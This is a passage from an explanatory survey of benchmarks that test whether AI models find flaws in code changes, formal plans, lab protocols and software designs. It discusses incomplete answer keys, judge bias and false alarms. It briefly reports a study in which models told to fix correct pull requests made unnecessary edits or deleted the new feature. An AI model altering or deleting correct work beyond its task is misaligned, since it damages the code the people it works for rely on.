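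The answer key probably favours CRBugBench as well. Pereira and colleagues also traced fixes back with `git blame`, but they describe no later check that the pull request introduced the bug. The "verified" in the name of their 174-task set comes from SWE-bench Verified, where people checked the repair tasks. Requiring a single pull request removes only some of the wrong entries, and the rest lower every system's score.

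The difference in how many comments each benchmark counts has the opposite effect. CRBugBench counts only the first five findings, while CR-Bench-v2 counts every comment. GPT-5.2 with Reflexion wrote about 1,600 comments on CR-Bench-v2, or roughly nine per pull request. A cap of five could only have lowered CR-Bench-v2's scores.

The choice of judge seems to matter less. For GPT-5-mini with Reflexion, detection rates ranged from 28.2% to 37.4% across the three judges, which is far too narrow a range to explain the gap between 33% and 72%. Running Opus 5 in the same agent on the 174 tasks of CR-Bench-v2 would settle what explains the rest of the gap.

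The difference is larger when there is no diff. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to audit whole projects as they stood in January 2025 and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An agent told to check an entire project reported a handful of problems and found less than 1% of these bugs. Even with each project split into small groups of files and a separate session for each group, the best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found only 20.8%. The same model finds 57% in CRBugBench's public tasks. The bugs differ, but a diff evidently helps a lot, because it reduces a project of many thousands of lines to a few hundred.

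Paina and colleagues also found that recall correlated strongly with the number of findings (0.94), while precision hardly changed and never exceeded 8.1%. Precision was low mostly because the answer key left out real bugs that the agents found, most of which the maintainers hadn't fixed. A panel of models that tried to demonstrate each bug confirmed 84% of a sample of the findings that didn't match the key, and a human check largely agreed.

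### Results for newer models

Neither CRBugBench nor CR-Bench-v2 includes a model released since September 2026. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind CRBugBench) tests some newer models on SecPRBench, a benchmark of security flaws built from 265 real changes to nine large projects, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. Developers had merged all of these changes before anyone reported the flaw. To confirm that a change had made the flaw reachable, the researchers took an input that triggers the flaw and, for most cases, ran it on the code before the change, after the change and after the repair. This is much stronger evidence than SZZ provides.

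The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three quarters. The first two scored highest, but the differences among the four were within the margin of error. Easy flaws hide most of the difference between strong and weak models. On flaws that few other agents found, the top four still found about half, while the other four found at most a fifth. There were 23 flaws that no model found.

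The 78.1% doesn't show progress since Opus 5's 64.2% on late-caught bugs, because the projects, languages and flaws are different. The failures are similar, though. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported something in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. The equivalent share calculated from CRBugBench's figures is about 55%.

Recall depended partly on the software around the model. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered recall by 8.3 points compared with the same model in the ordinary Codex agent, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent, Defending Code, raised recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but cost more and produced more findings to read. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the models tested. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict 96.9% of the time, but both judges come from Anthropic, so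 this isn't a strong check for favouritism.

None of these results show how the newest models treat correct changes. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested this on a small scale by telling models to review and fix five correct pull requests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made unnecessary edits in all 25 of its runs. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 20 of 25 and deleted the new feature in the other five. The instruction to "fix" may have encouraged editing, and five pull requests are too few to give a reliable rate.

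### Reviews that take several rounds

All of these benchmarks stop after one review, before the author revises the change. Suppose the author of the subscription-reminder change replaces `<` with `<=` after the first review. A good reviewer should then recognise that this fixes the seven-day slip, remember that the nightly repeats remain, and check whether the revision has broken anything else.

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MCR-Bench, which has 2,269 tasks in five programming languages, averaging 3.8 review rounds each. For each round, the answer key lists the defects that human reviewers had raised and marks each as new, open, resolved or reopened. The model sees the current diff and the earlier discussion, and must report the defects and their states.

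The discussion may already name a defect that is still open, so the scores don't purely measure the ability to find flaws. Only about 35% of the entries concern what the program does, and the rest concern naming, layout, tests and structure.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall F1, 0.55, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.54. F1 fell over the rounds for most models, but not all:

| Model | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 8 |
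|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing history that the model has to keep track of. That is plausible, but pull requests that need eight rounds are probably also harder from the start, and the table doesn't separate the two effects. Few reviews run that long, either. The round 10 scores are all simple fractions such as 1/3 and 2/7, which suggests that they come from a handful of tasks at most.

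The errors are more direct evidence of a memory problem. Even when Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified a defect, it gave the wrong state about a fifth of the time, and Qwen3 Max did so more than half the time. The most common mistake was to report a resolved defect as new. About a third of the false alarms occurred because the model confused which version of the code a defect belonged to. A quarter of the misses were open defects that the model had stopped mentioning. In another 15% of the misses, the model mistook a partial fix for a complete one, like a reviewer who approves the reminder program once it uses `<=`.

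## Can models find flaws in plans that a program can check?

The answer keys for code all had gaps, so a finding that wasn't in the key could still be right. Formal plans avoid this problem. Researchers write them in a strict notation, usually PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), so a program can check whether a plan is valid and, if it isn't, find where it first goes wrong.

### Two ways for a plan to fail

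Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, give the standard definition. A state is a set of facts, such as "the red block is on the table". An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. For a state s and a goal g:

- an action is possible if preconditions ⊆ s
- the next state is (s − facts made false) ∪ facts made true
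- the goal is met if g ⊆ s

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action can be executed when its turn comes and the final state meets the goal. An invalid plan therefore either includes an action that can't be executed or can be executed in full without meeting the goal.

The usual practice ground is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if it is empty, the block is on the table and the block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Suppose that a blue block is on a yellow one, which is on a red one, which is on the table. The goal is to have red on top of blue, and someone proposes this plan:

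| Step | What it needs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack blue from yellow | blue on yellow, blue clear, hand empty | The hand holds blue, and yellow is now clear. |
| 2. Put down blue | hand holding blue | Blue is on the table, and the hand is empty. |
| 3. Pick up red | red on the table, red clear, hand empty | This fails because yellow is still on red. |
| 4. Stack red on blue | hand holding red, blue clear | The plan never gets this far. |

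A verdict would be "invalid", a location would be "step 3", and a full critique would be "Step 3 can't be executed because red isn't clear", from which the author can see that the yellow block has to be moved first. A reviewer who wrongly believed that the hand was still holding the blue block would get the verdict and the location right but the critique wrong.

If the plan had stopped after step 2, every action would work but red would not be on blue, so the critique would have to identify the unmet part of the goal rather than a faulty step.

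### A complete answer key

VAL, a validator that Howey, Long and Fox described in 2004, does this checking automatically. It reports the first action that can't be executed and the missing preconditions, according to *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). If all the actions can be executed, VAL lists any unmet parts of the goal.

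By definition, a plan can have only two kinds of flaw, and the plan validator VAL checks for both. No code-review benchmark has such a complete check. A reviewer who reports a flaw in a plan that VAL accepts is wrong, so nobody has to judge whether extra findings are real, and builders can make thousands of new items without paying anyone to label them.

However, the answer key is complete only in a narrow sense. Once an action fails, there is no agreed state from which to judge later actions. In the example, step 4 also has an unmet precondition, but only because step 3 failed, and counting that as a second flaw is a matter of convention. VAL also checks plans only against the formal description, which may be incomplete. If the real table had room for only two blocks and the description omitted that limit, VAL would approve a plan that needs room for three.

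A valid plan can still contain unnecessary actions, such as picking up a block and putting it straight back down. ACPBench has a separate task for finding these actions. Finding them is much harder in general than checking validity, which only requires following the steps in order.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

Early tests of language models as plan checkers went badly. Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write plans for 100 random Blocksworld problems and used GPT-4 again to check them. When the checker rejected a plan, it explained why and the writer tried again, for up to 15 rounds. VAL then gave the true verdict on the 100 final plans:

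| | Valid plans (55) | Invalid plans (45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 accepted | 54 | 38 |
| GPT-4 rejected | 1 | 7 |

GPT-4 judged 61 of the 100 plans correctly, but it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false acceptance rate of 84%. Valmeekam and colleagues call these false acceptances "false positives", because a positive in their paper is a plan judged valid. In code review, a false positive usually means the opposite mistake, a false alarm.

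That rate overstates how often GPT-4 accepted invalid plans. The loop stopped as soon as the checker accepted a plan, so most of the invalid plans that it correctly rejected were sent back for revision and aren't in the table. The loop ran for 3.48 rounds on average, which implies about 248 earlier rejections. If all of those rejected plans were invalid, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. The true rate is between 13% and 84%. Only the final plans matter to someone using the system, though, and 38 of the 92 that GPT-4 approved didn't work.

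Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, removed this selection effect by giving GPT-4 plans of known kinds. For each of 100 Blocksworld problems, they produced a correct plan, a plan with an action that can't be executed, a plan whose actions all work but miss the goal, and a random plan. They also sampled a plan that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 had to give a verdict and, for an invalid plan, name either the first failing action with its missing preconditions or the unmet parts of the goal. A script compared its answers with VAL's. For the four constructed kinds, the number of right answers out of 100 was:

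| Kind of plan | Verdict | Kind of flaw | Full critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Action can't be executed | 70 | 63 | 8 |
| Goal missed | 98 | 12 | 12 |
| Random | 100 | 94 | 2 |

(For a correct plan, the right answer in every column is that there is no flaw.)

GPT-4 correctly rejected 268 of the 300 invalid plans, but only 22 of those rejections came with a correct critique. Some of the invalid plans contained only actions that worked but still missed the goal. GPT-4 rejected 98 of these but recognised the problem in just 12. In Mahmud's audit of newer models reviewing circuits, by contrast, correct verdicts usually came with correct explanations.

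One of the printed examples has the same flaw as the plan above. The ninth step is to pick up the red block while the blue block is on top of it. GPT-4 correctly called the plan invalid but gave the wrong explanation. It said that the seventh step failed because the blue block was on the yellow one, but the seventh step works and the blue block was on the red one.

It accepted 17 of the 45 invalid plans that GPT-4 had written (38%). This is less than half the rate in the 2023 table, although the prompt was also different.

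Stechly and colleagues repeated the test on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block and "harmony" for an empty hand. GPT-4 rejected 298 of the 300 invalid plans, but also 97 of the 100 correct ones. Models also wrongly reject correct code, though less often.

Both papers conclude that detailed feedback hardly helps the model that writes the plans, as long as the verdicts are right. Their Blocksworld results are less clear. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 eventually solved 60% of the problems when VAL reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when VAL also described the first error. In the 2023 experiment, the figures were 74% and 86%, each from only 50 problems. Detailed feedback made little difference in Mystery Blocksworld or in the two kinds of puzzle that Stechly and colleagues also tried. In ordinary Blocksworld, a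 correct critique seems to have helped quite a lot, so GPT-4's inability to write one matters more there.

### Reasoning models are much better at it

The GPT-4 results no longer describe what language models can do. The first sign came in late 2024, when Kokel and colleagues at IBM tested models on ACPBench, which covers 13 planning domains, including Blocksworld, a set of Mars rovers and a ferry that carries cars. In its validation task, a model either answers a yes-or-no question about a sequence of actions or chooses among four descriptions of it: the sequence contains a nonsensical action, contains an action that can't be executed, misses the goal, or is a valid plan.

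| Model | Yes or no | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.2% | 62.9% |
| o1-preview | 90.0% | 63.1% |

OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model (one with extended thinking). Kokel and colleagues report that the o1 models made no notable progress on yes-or-no questions overall, except on validation, where o1-preview scored 11 points above the best conventional model. It did worse when it had to choose which of four descriptions applied, scoring 70.8% with no worked examples in the prompt. Each format had about 130 questions, so the difference between the yes-or-no and four-option scores may be due to chance.

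In a successor, ACPBench Hard, the model receives a flawed plan and must give the number of the first step that fails. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The average score was 45.5%, but that includes tiny models and runs without reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1% when it reasoned before answering.

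GPT-4 correctly identified both the failing step and its missing preconditions in only 8% of inexecutable plans. This figure isn't directly comparable with results on ACPBench Hard, which doesn't ask for the preconditions and covers more domains. Even so, language models can now locate the flaw in a formal plan, at least for plans of the size tested.

How often these models reject correct plans is less certain. The answer to ACPBench Hard's validation question is always a step number, so a model has no way to accept a plan, and the benchmark can't measure false rejection. A model that behaved as GPT-4 did in Mystery Blocksworld could still score well. Huang and colleagues also left out the leading proprietary models, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Those models are probably better than GPT-4 at checking plans too, since current models write much better plans than it did. *Frontier Large Language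 Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) found what its title states, counting a problem as solved only if VAL approved the plan.

The position of the flaw can also make a test easier than it looks. To make ACPBench's inexecutable plans, Kokel and colleagues worked backwards from the end of a plan until they could replace an action with an impossible one, then cut off everything after it. The impossible action is therefore always the last, so a reviewer asked to locate it could answer "the last step" every time and always be right. Plans that models get wrong by themselves tend to fail early. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) ran model-written plans through VAL and found that 58.3% of the invalid ones failed at the first action. A reviewer who always answered "step 1" for those invalid plans would be right more than half the time.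 A benchmark that asks for locations should report what such a fixed answer would score.

### Where reasoning helps less

Huang and colleagues compared eight planning tasks and found that they draw on two fairly separate abilities. The first, keeping track of what each action needs and changes, is most of what validating a plan requires, and it improves with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, working out what could happen across all possible sequences of actions, barely improved with either. Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% on questions about which facts could ever come true and 6.9% on questions about which actions could ever become possible.

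To criticise a goal and not just a plan, a reviewer must be able to recognise when no plan could achieve it. Finding a step that fails only requires following one sequence of actions, but showing that a goal is impossible requires ruling out every sequence. A reviewer who can't do that may ask the author to fix a plan for an impossible goal.

Having a model write a program to do the checking can make it less accurate. When Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a program to encode each problem and explore its states, its validation score fell from 93.1% to 55.4%. They break down the failures on two other tasks, where most of the errors came from programs that described the problem wrongly or explored it wrongly. Whenever a program explored the right states, the final answer was right.

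The models also seem to have information about flaws that doesn't appear in their output. Saunders and colleagues suspected the same of much older models. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the internal activations of Qwen3.5 models, whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' stated judgements were right 50% of the time.

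The length of a plan may also limit how well models can check it. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) examines whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, can learn from short plans to check longer ones. It proves that this is possible in "well-formed" domains, which include many of the standard ones, and in domains where actions never make a fact false. For formal plans in general, its analysis suggests that what a transformer learns from short plans won't carry over to longer ones. The result is about what a network can learn from examples, so it doesn't rule out a model checking longer plans by calling VAL.

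### Wrong labels and unstable judges

Most people write plans in ordinary language, which VAL can't check directly. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system in which language models translate a request into PDDL and correct the translation, a conventional planner finds a plan, and a model translates the plan back into ordinary language. While testing the system on Natural Plan, a Google benchmark with tasks such as scheduling meetings and planning trips, the researchers found problems with the benchmark's answer key.

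Some calendar questions have several valid answers, but the answer key lists only one. In the trip questions, the key counts a travel day as a day in both cities. If someone wants three days in Paris and then three in Rome, and flies on day 3, the trip ends on day 5. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count the travel day only for the departure city, so their trip ends on day 6 and the benchmark marks it wrong.

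This may explain why GPT-5.4, with the planner's help, solved only 3.3% of Natural Plan's trips, even though it solved more than 80% of the benchmark's calendar and meeting questions and between 90% and 100% of the problems in each of four sets of formal planning tasks. Gemini 3 Flash solved 98% of the trips. The gap probably reflects how each model counts travel days more than how well it plans. If a flaw-finding test used this answer key, a reviewer who approved the six-day trip would be marked as missing a flaw.

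La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score plans written in ordinary language by comparing each one with the answer key. They then had it judge the same GPT-5.4 plans three times. For plans GPT-5.4 wrote alone, the success rate varied between the three rounds of judging by an average of 6.8 percentage points across seven tasks, and by 12 points for planning meetings. On each of the three Natural Plan tasks, GPT-5.4 alone and GPT-5.4 with the planner differed by at most four points, which is too little to tell which did better given that variation.

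The judge was also unstable on formal tasks. On logistics problems, in which trucks and planes deliver packages, the three success rates it gave GPT-5.4's own plans spanned 10 percentage points. Armony and colleagues took model-written plans from the same family of benchmarks, converted them to PDDL with a simple program, and checked them with VAL, which always gives the same plan the same verdict.

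## Can flaws be scored in designs and proposals that no program can check?

VAL can check a formal plan because somebody has already written down every rule and the goal. Designs rarely come with such a complete specification. Suppose the company with the subscription reminders asks for a design before anyone writes code. An engineer proposes a program that, each night, finds the customers who are due a reminder, records in a database that they have had one, and then sends the emails at 3 a.m. The database would have one backup, on the same server.

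If the program crashes after recording a customer but before sending the email, that customer never gets a reminder. If the engineer swaps the two steps, a crash between them means the customer gets the same email again the next night. Both outcomes violate the requirement, "Send each customer one reminder", and nothing in it indicates which is worse. An engineer who has dealt with customers losing access without warning would probably call the proposed order a mistake, while one who has dealt with complaints about spam might have chosen it on purpose. A more elaborate design could make both failures rarer, but it would take more work to maintain.

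A test could show that a crash loses an email, but not that losing the email is worse than sending it twice. The specification doesn't cover that trade-off, so competent people can disagree about whether losing the email is a flaw. Benchmark builders have tried three substitutes for an executable check: having experts mark the flaws, planting errors in good work, and using later events, such as a retraction, as evidence of flaws.

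### Experts who mark the flaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long written solutions and arguments with known errors. None contains designs, but a legal or medical argument, like a design, can't be checked by running it.

| Dataset | Size and subject | Where the errors come from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 planted them, and the researchers checked and revised them |
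| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 hard science questions | GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts rewrote most of them to be subtler |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4 made the mistakes itself, and clinicians described them |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued both sides of each question, and experts marked every sentence |
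| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 planted bugs, and tests confirmed them |

In CELS, two experts read each sentence about surgery or Lojban, and three read each sentence about law. A sentence counts as flawed if at least two experts objected to it, correct if none did, and ambiguous if only one did. Scoring excludes the 890 ambiguous sentences, which are 18% of the 4,843.

In surgery, the two doctors agreed that 598 sentences were flawed, and only one of them objected to another 479. If one doctor alone had written the answer key, the other would on average have seen nothing wrong with 29% of its entries. Leaving out the disputed sentences makes the key more trustworthy but restricts the test to flaws that experts agree on. That would probably exclude the order of the steps in the reminder design.

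Experts agreed far more often where they could support a verdict with a test. In Python650, each annotator had to supply either inputs that the program handled correctly or one that it got wrong, and the two annotators agreed on 96.6% of the programs (kappa 0.93). In CELS, kappa was 0.66 for Lojban, 0.58 for surgery and 0.52 for law. (The second Lojban expert thought neither answer was grammatical in 18 of the 48 questions, because of a rule that Lojban speakers dispute.) The two clinicians who answered each medical question chose the same option out of five only 61% of the time, although they could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question.

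Experts' expectations can also affect their marks. Partway through the medical dataset, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. The clinician who worked on every question agreed with the model 69% of the time before hearing this and 58% of the time afterwards. The other clinicians' agreement with the model didn't change.

Recchia and colleagues then asked five models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. These are the results for GPQA Diamond Plus, where the model had to identify the first error in a flawed solution:

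| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | First error identified | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost every flawed solution, largely because it rejected most solutions, including most of the correct ones. It found the right error in only about half of the flawed ones.

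The middle column is stricter than it looks, because people can disagree about which step of a misleading argument is the first wrong one. Even a language model shown the correct and flawed solutions side by side agreed with the experts about the first error in only 74% of cases. A Claude model judged whether the explanations matched, which may have favoured the two Claude models. All five models are well out of date, so the gap between rejecting a flawed solution and explaining the flaw may be smaller for current ones.

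On the medical questions, o3-mini gave the right verdict 84% of the time and named the experts' objection in 66% of flawed answers. Clinicians who had not helped write the answer key scored 58% and 34% on the same two measures. The models may well have been better at this task, but the clinicians scored low partly because clinicians often disagree with each other.

In the hardest task, arguments about programs reached the right conclusion for a wrong reason. The best model's explanation of the error matched the annotator's in 24% of cases, and a second annotator's matched in only 26%, so a low score on this task may be a poor measure of the reviewer's ability. Design documents contain many such arguments. For example, an engineer can choose a sensible database and justify the choice badly.

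### Errors planted in laboratory protocols

A laboratory protocol is a written procedure for an experiment. Carrying one out to check it takes materials and often days of work, so benchmark builders instead plant an error in a protocol they believe is sound. ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 collection of biology tasks called LAB-Bench, did this with multiple-choice questions. The options make the task easier, because a model only has to recognise the right correction.

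*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, ProtocolQA2, which has 125 tasks and no multiple-choice options. Biologists altered each protocol, for example by changing an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would unambiguously go wrong. They then described the bad result and asked which error would cause it. On the types of task that appear in both the old and new collections, models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower in the new one.

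Requiring an unambiguous failure keeps trade-offs out of the answer key. But the description of the bad result gives the model the same kind of help as a bug report in SWE-bench. The instructions also call for only one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. That makes answers easy to grade, but it hides how many false alarms a model would raise without that limit.

Each protocol in BioLP-Bench contains a mistake that would make the experiment fail, along with harmless changes that the model should ignore. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 800 cases and that o4-mini scored 45.1%. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0% in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which doesn't include any of the leading closed models.

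A model that has read the original protocol in training might notice a planted change from memory. To prevent this, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench by having scientists write down 52 procedures that they had used in the lab and that weren't online, with three questions about each. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, and every model OpenAI tested at the time scored lower.

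*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a harder version of the task, which gives neither options nor a description of what went wrong. It uses 2,000 protocols with one planted error each, with 500 protocols for each of four error types. The model has to name the type of error and repair the protocol. Two LLM judges score the repair, giving full marks if it resolves the defect and is consistent with the original protocol, and half marks if it is partly right.

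| Planted error | GPT-5.6 Sol: type named | GPT-5.6 Sol: repair score | Claude Opus 5: type named | Claude Opus 5: repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity, condition or reagent | 72.6% | 52.6 | 79.4% | 61.2 |
| Two steps that contradict each other | 48.4% | 55.3 | 54.4% | 56.2 |
| Missing step | 79.6% | 39.0 | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Vague instruction | 48.2% | 26.8 | 47.4% | 25.3 |

Each measure is an imperfect test of flaw-finding. Both models repaired contradictions better than they labelled them, so they must sometimes have understood the problem but put it in the wrong category. When a step was missing, they usually recognised the type of error but often failed to restore the step properly.

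A reviewer may be unable to repair the vague instructions because the specification is incomplete. In one example, Li and colleagues replace "Add 500 μL of PBS" (a salt solution) with "add an appropriate amount of buffer". A reviewer can see that the amount is missing, but may have no way to work out that it should be 500 μL. The most useful response would be to ask the author, as Li and colleagues want their own system to do when the evidence doesn't settle a question. But a reviewer who asked would presumably get a poor repair score. The vague version may not even be flawed, since an experienced biologist may know how much to add.

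Li and colleagues also collected 259 errors that teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, had made in their own protocols. Biologists found and corrected these errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged a repair score of 35.9 on the planted errors and 39.5 on the natural ones, but it named the error type less often on the natural ones (43.6% against 50.8%). These results don't clearly show that planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones, as small mutations were in code. However, the natural set includes only errors that a reader noticed.

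Every item in that benchmark contains an error. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, included correct protocols, in a test set of 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps:

| Model | Flawed protocols flagged | Correct protocols flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioPRM (trained for this task) | 79.6% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 50.6% | 9.5% |

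GPT-6 Luna looks more careful when false alarms are counted by step, because it flagged only 8.4% of correct steps. But the protocols average 4.4 steps, so if its false alarms were independent, it would have about a 32% chance of raising at least one in a correct protocol of that length (1 − (1 − 0.084)^4.4). A longer design document would give a reviewer many more chances to raise a false alarm.

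BioPRM's lead over the general models is hard to interpret because BioPRM was trained on planted errors made in the same way as those in the test. Shao and colleagues warn that a protocol isn't wrong just because it differs from a reference, since there may be several valid ways to do an experiment. Some of the general models' alarms that the benchmark counts as false may be fair criticisms of the published protocols, which it treats as correct.

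### Errors that came to light later

A benchmark can use errors discovered in real work instead of planting them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduces SPOT, which contains errors in scientific manuscripts that their authors publicly acknowledged or that led to a retraction. An author's admission is strong evidence that a flaw is real, because authors have good reason to defend their work.

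It is much weaker evidence that the rest of the paper is sound. According to the SPOT paper, manuscripts may contain smaller errors that nobody has recorded, and an author's note may give one location for a mistake that affects several results. A model that points to one of these unrecorded errors or locations can be marked wrong. A model is also sometimes marked right for naming the correct theorem when its objection has nothing to do with the actual error. The paper therefore recommends that experts check the findings again, so even this kind of answer key still requires expert judgement.

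For software proposals, the later event is usually a decision. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI built from paid software work, includes 265 manager tasks. According to *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), each task gives the model a problem report and at least two competing proposals, each of which restates the problem, explains its cause and suggests a solution. The model gets credit for picking the proposal that the project chose.

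GPT-5 picked the right proposal in 44.2% of the tasks, or 47.2% when it could also inspect the code. A small model that Tan and colleagues trained for the task reached 53.2%. Random guessing would get at most about 27%, based on their breakdown by number of proposals, so the models have some of the judgement the task requires.

A correct pick doesn't show that the model can name a flaw in the proposals it turned down. It returns only a choice, and it could have made that choice because the winner was clearer or more detailed. The losing proposals may not have a flaw to name, either. Tan and colleagues studied 339 such decisions in which the project's maintainers had given their reasons, and sorted them by the main one:

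- risk and safety, 43% (for example, a small change that is easy to verify)
- depth of the fix, 29% (removing the cause, not just the symptom)
- maintainability, 16%
- other reasons, 12% (including 14 cases in which the faster proposal won a tie)

In all 339 cases, the maintainers compared the proposals rather than judging each one alone. In 86 cases they preferred a minimal change with little risk of breaking anything, and in 68 they preferred the proposal that dealt with the root cause, so the same narrow fix could be chosen in one project and rejected in another. If a maintainer picks the design that records reminders before sending them, that choice doesn't show that the maintainer thinks the reverse order is wrong.

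The task also has no "none of these" option. One proposal always corresponds to the solution the project adopted, so the task doesn't test whether a model can recognise that every proposal is bad. Tan and colleagues point out that proposals written by AI agents may all be wrong, and that a model that can only choose among them can't correct the problem even if it detects it. Their own system therefore also writes an improved proposal.

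Their data, which covers 2,852 issues and includes the maintainers' stated reasons, could support a more direct test. Benchmark builders could show a model one rejected proposal, ask what is wrong with it, and compare its answer with the maintainers' reasons. They would first have to remove the many cases in which the maintainers only preferred another option.

### Software designs and research plans

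Tests that ask a model to review a whole software design are much less developed than those for code. A 2025 literature review by Schmid and colleagues, summarised in *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026), found that research on language models and software architecture had largely neglected two tasks: evaluating qualities such as how easily a system can change, and checking whether a system conforms to its architecture. Many of the studies it reviewed also had no baseline for comparison.

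R2ABench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026), has models write an architecture from a set of requirements, so it measures design rather than review. Because no single test can run an architecture, it reports separate results for validity, structural consistency, semantic adequacy and supporting evidence. A reviewer's findings could be divided in the same way, since an undefined component in a diagram is much easier to verify than a poor choice of database.

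*Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to actual review. It divides the work into "review perspectives", rates their difficulty from 1 to 4, and marks those that require comparing several documents. Judging whether a design is feasible to build and maintain requires specialist knowledge, so specialists would need to write that part of a benchmark's answer key.

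Feasibility is a promising place to start with research plans because physics limits how far experts can reasonably disagree about it. *K-Bench* (2026) describes PhysDox, a benchmark that checks whether proposed protocols for measuring signals from the body are physically possible.

Changes that scientists make to a plan are weaker evidence of flaws. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks built from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real work. Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 59.2%, on rubrics for making such changes. But the scientists were adapting the protocols to new experiments, so a change doesn't imply that the original was flawed.

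### Scoring when experts disagree

Suppose that five engineers review the reminder design. All five object to keeping the only backup on the same server, three object to recording reminders before sending them, and four object to emailing people at 3 a.m. They rate the severity of these problems as 9, 3 and 1. Reviewer X reports only the backup. Reviewer Y reports the order of the steps and the hour, but misses the backup. Their recall depends on how the benchmark combines the engineers' opinions:

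| Scoring rule | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Key from one engineer, who accepts the order of the steps | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Key of flaws that a majority reported | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Each flaw weighted by its votes (5, 3 and 4) | 5/12 = 0.42 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Each flaw weighted by its severity (9, 3 and 1) | 9/13 = 0.69 | 4/13 = 0.31 |

With a single engineer's key, the result depends on which engineer the builders happened to ask. Y also loses precision, because the comment about the order of the steps counts as a false alarm even though three of the five engineers agree with it. The majority key fixes that, but it treats a 3–2 vote the same as a unanimous one.

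Weighting by votes makes the score reflect the disagreement, so nobody has to decide who was right about the order. However, votes measure agreement rather than importance, so the hour of the emails gets almost as much weight as the backup, even though a failed server could wipe out all the company's records.

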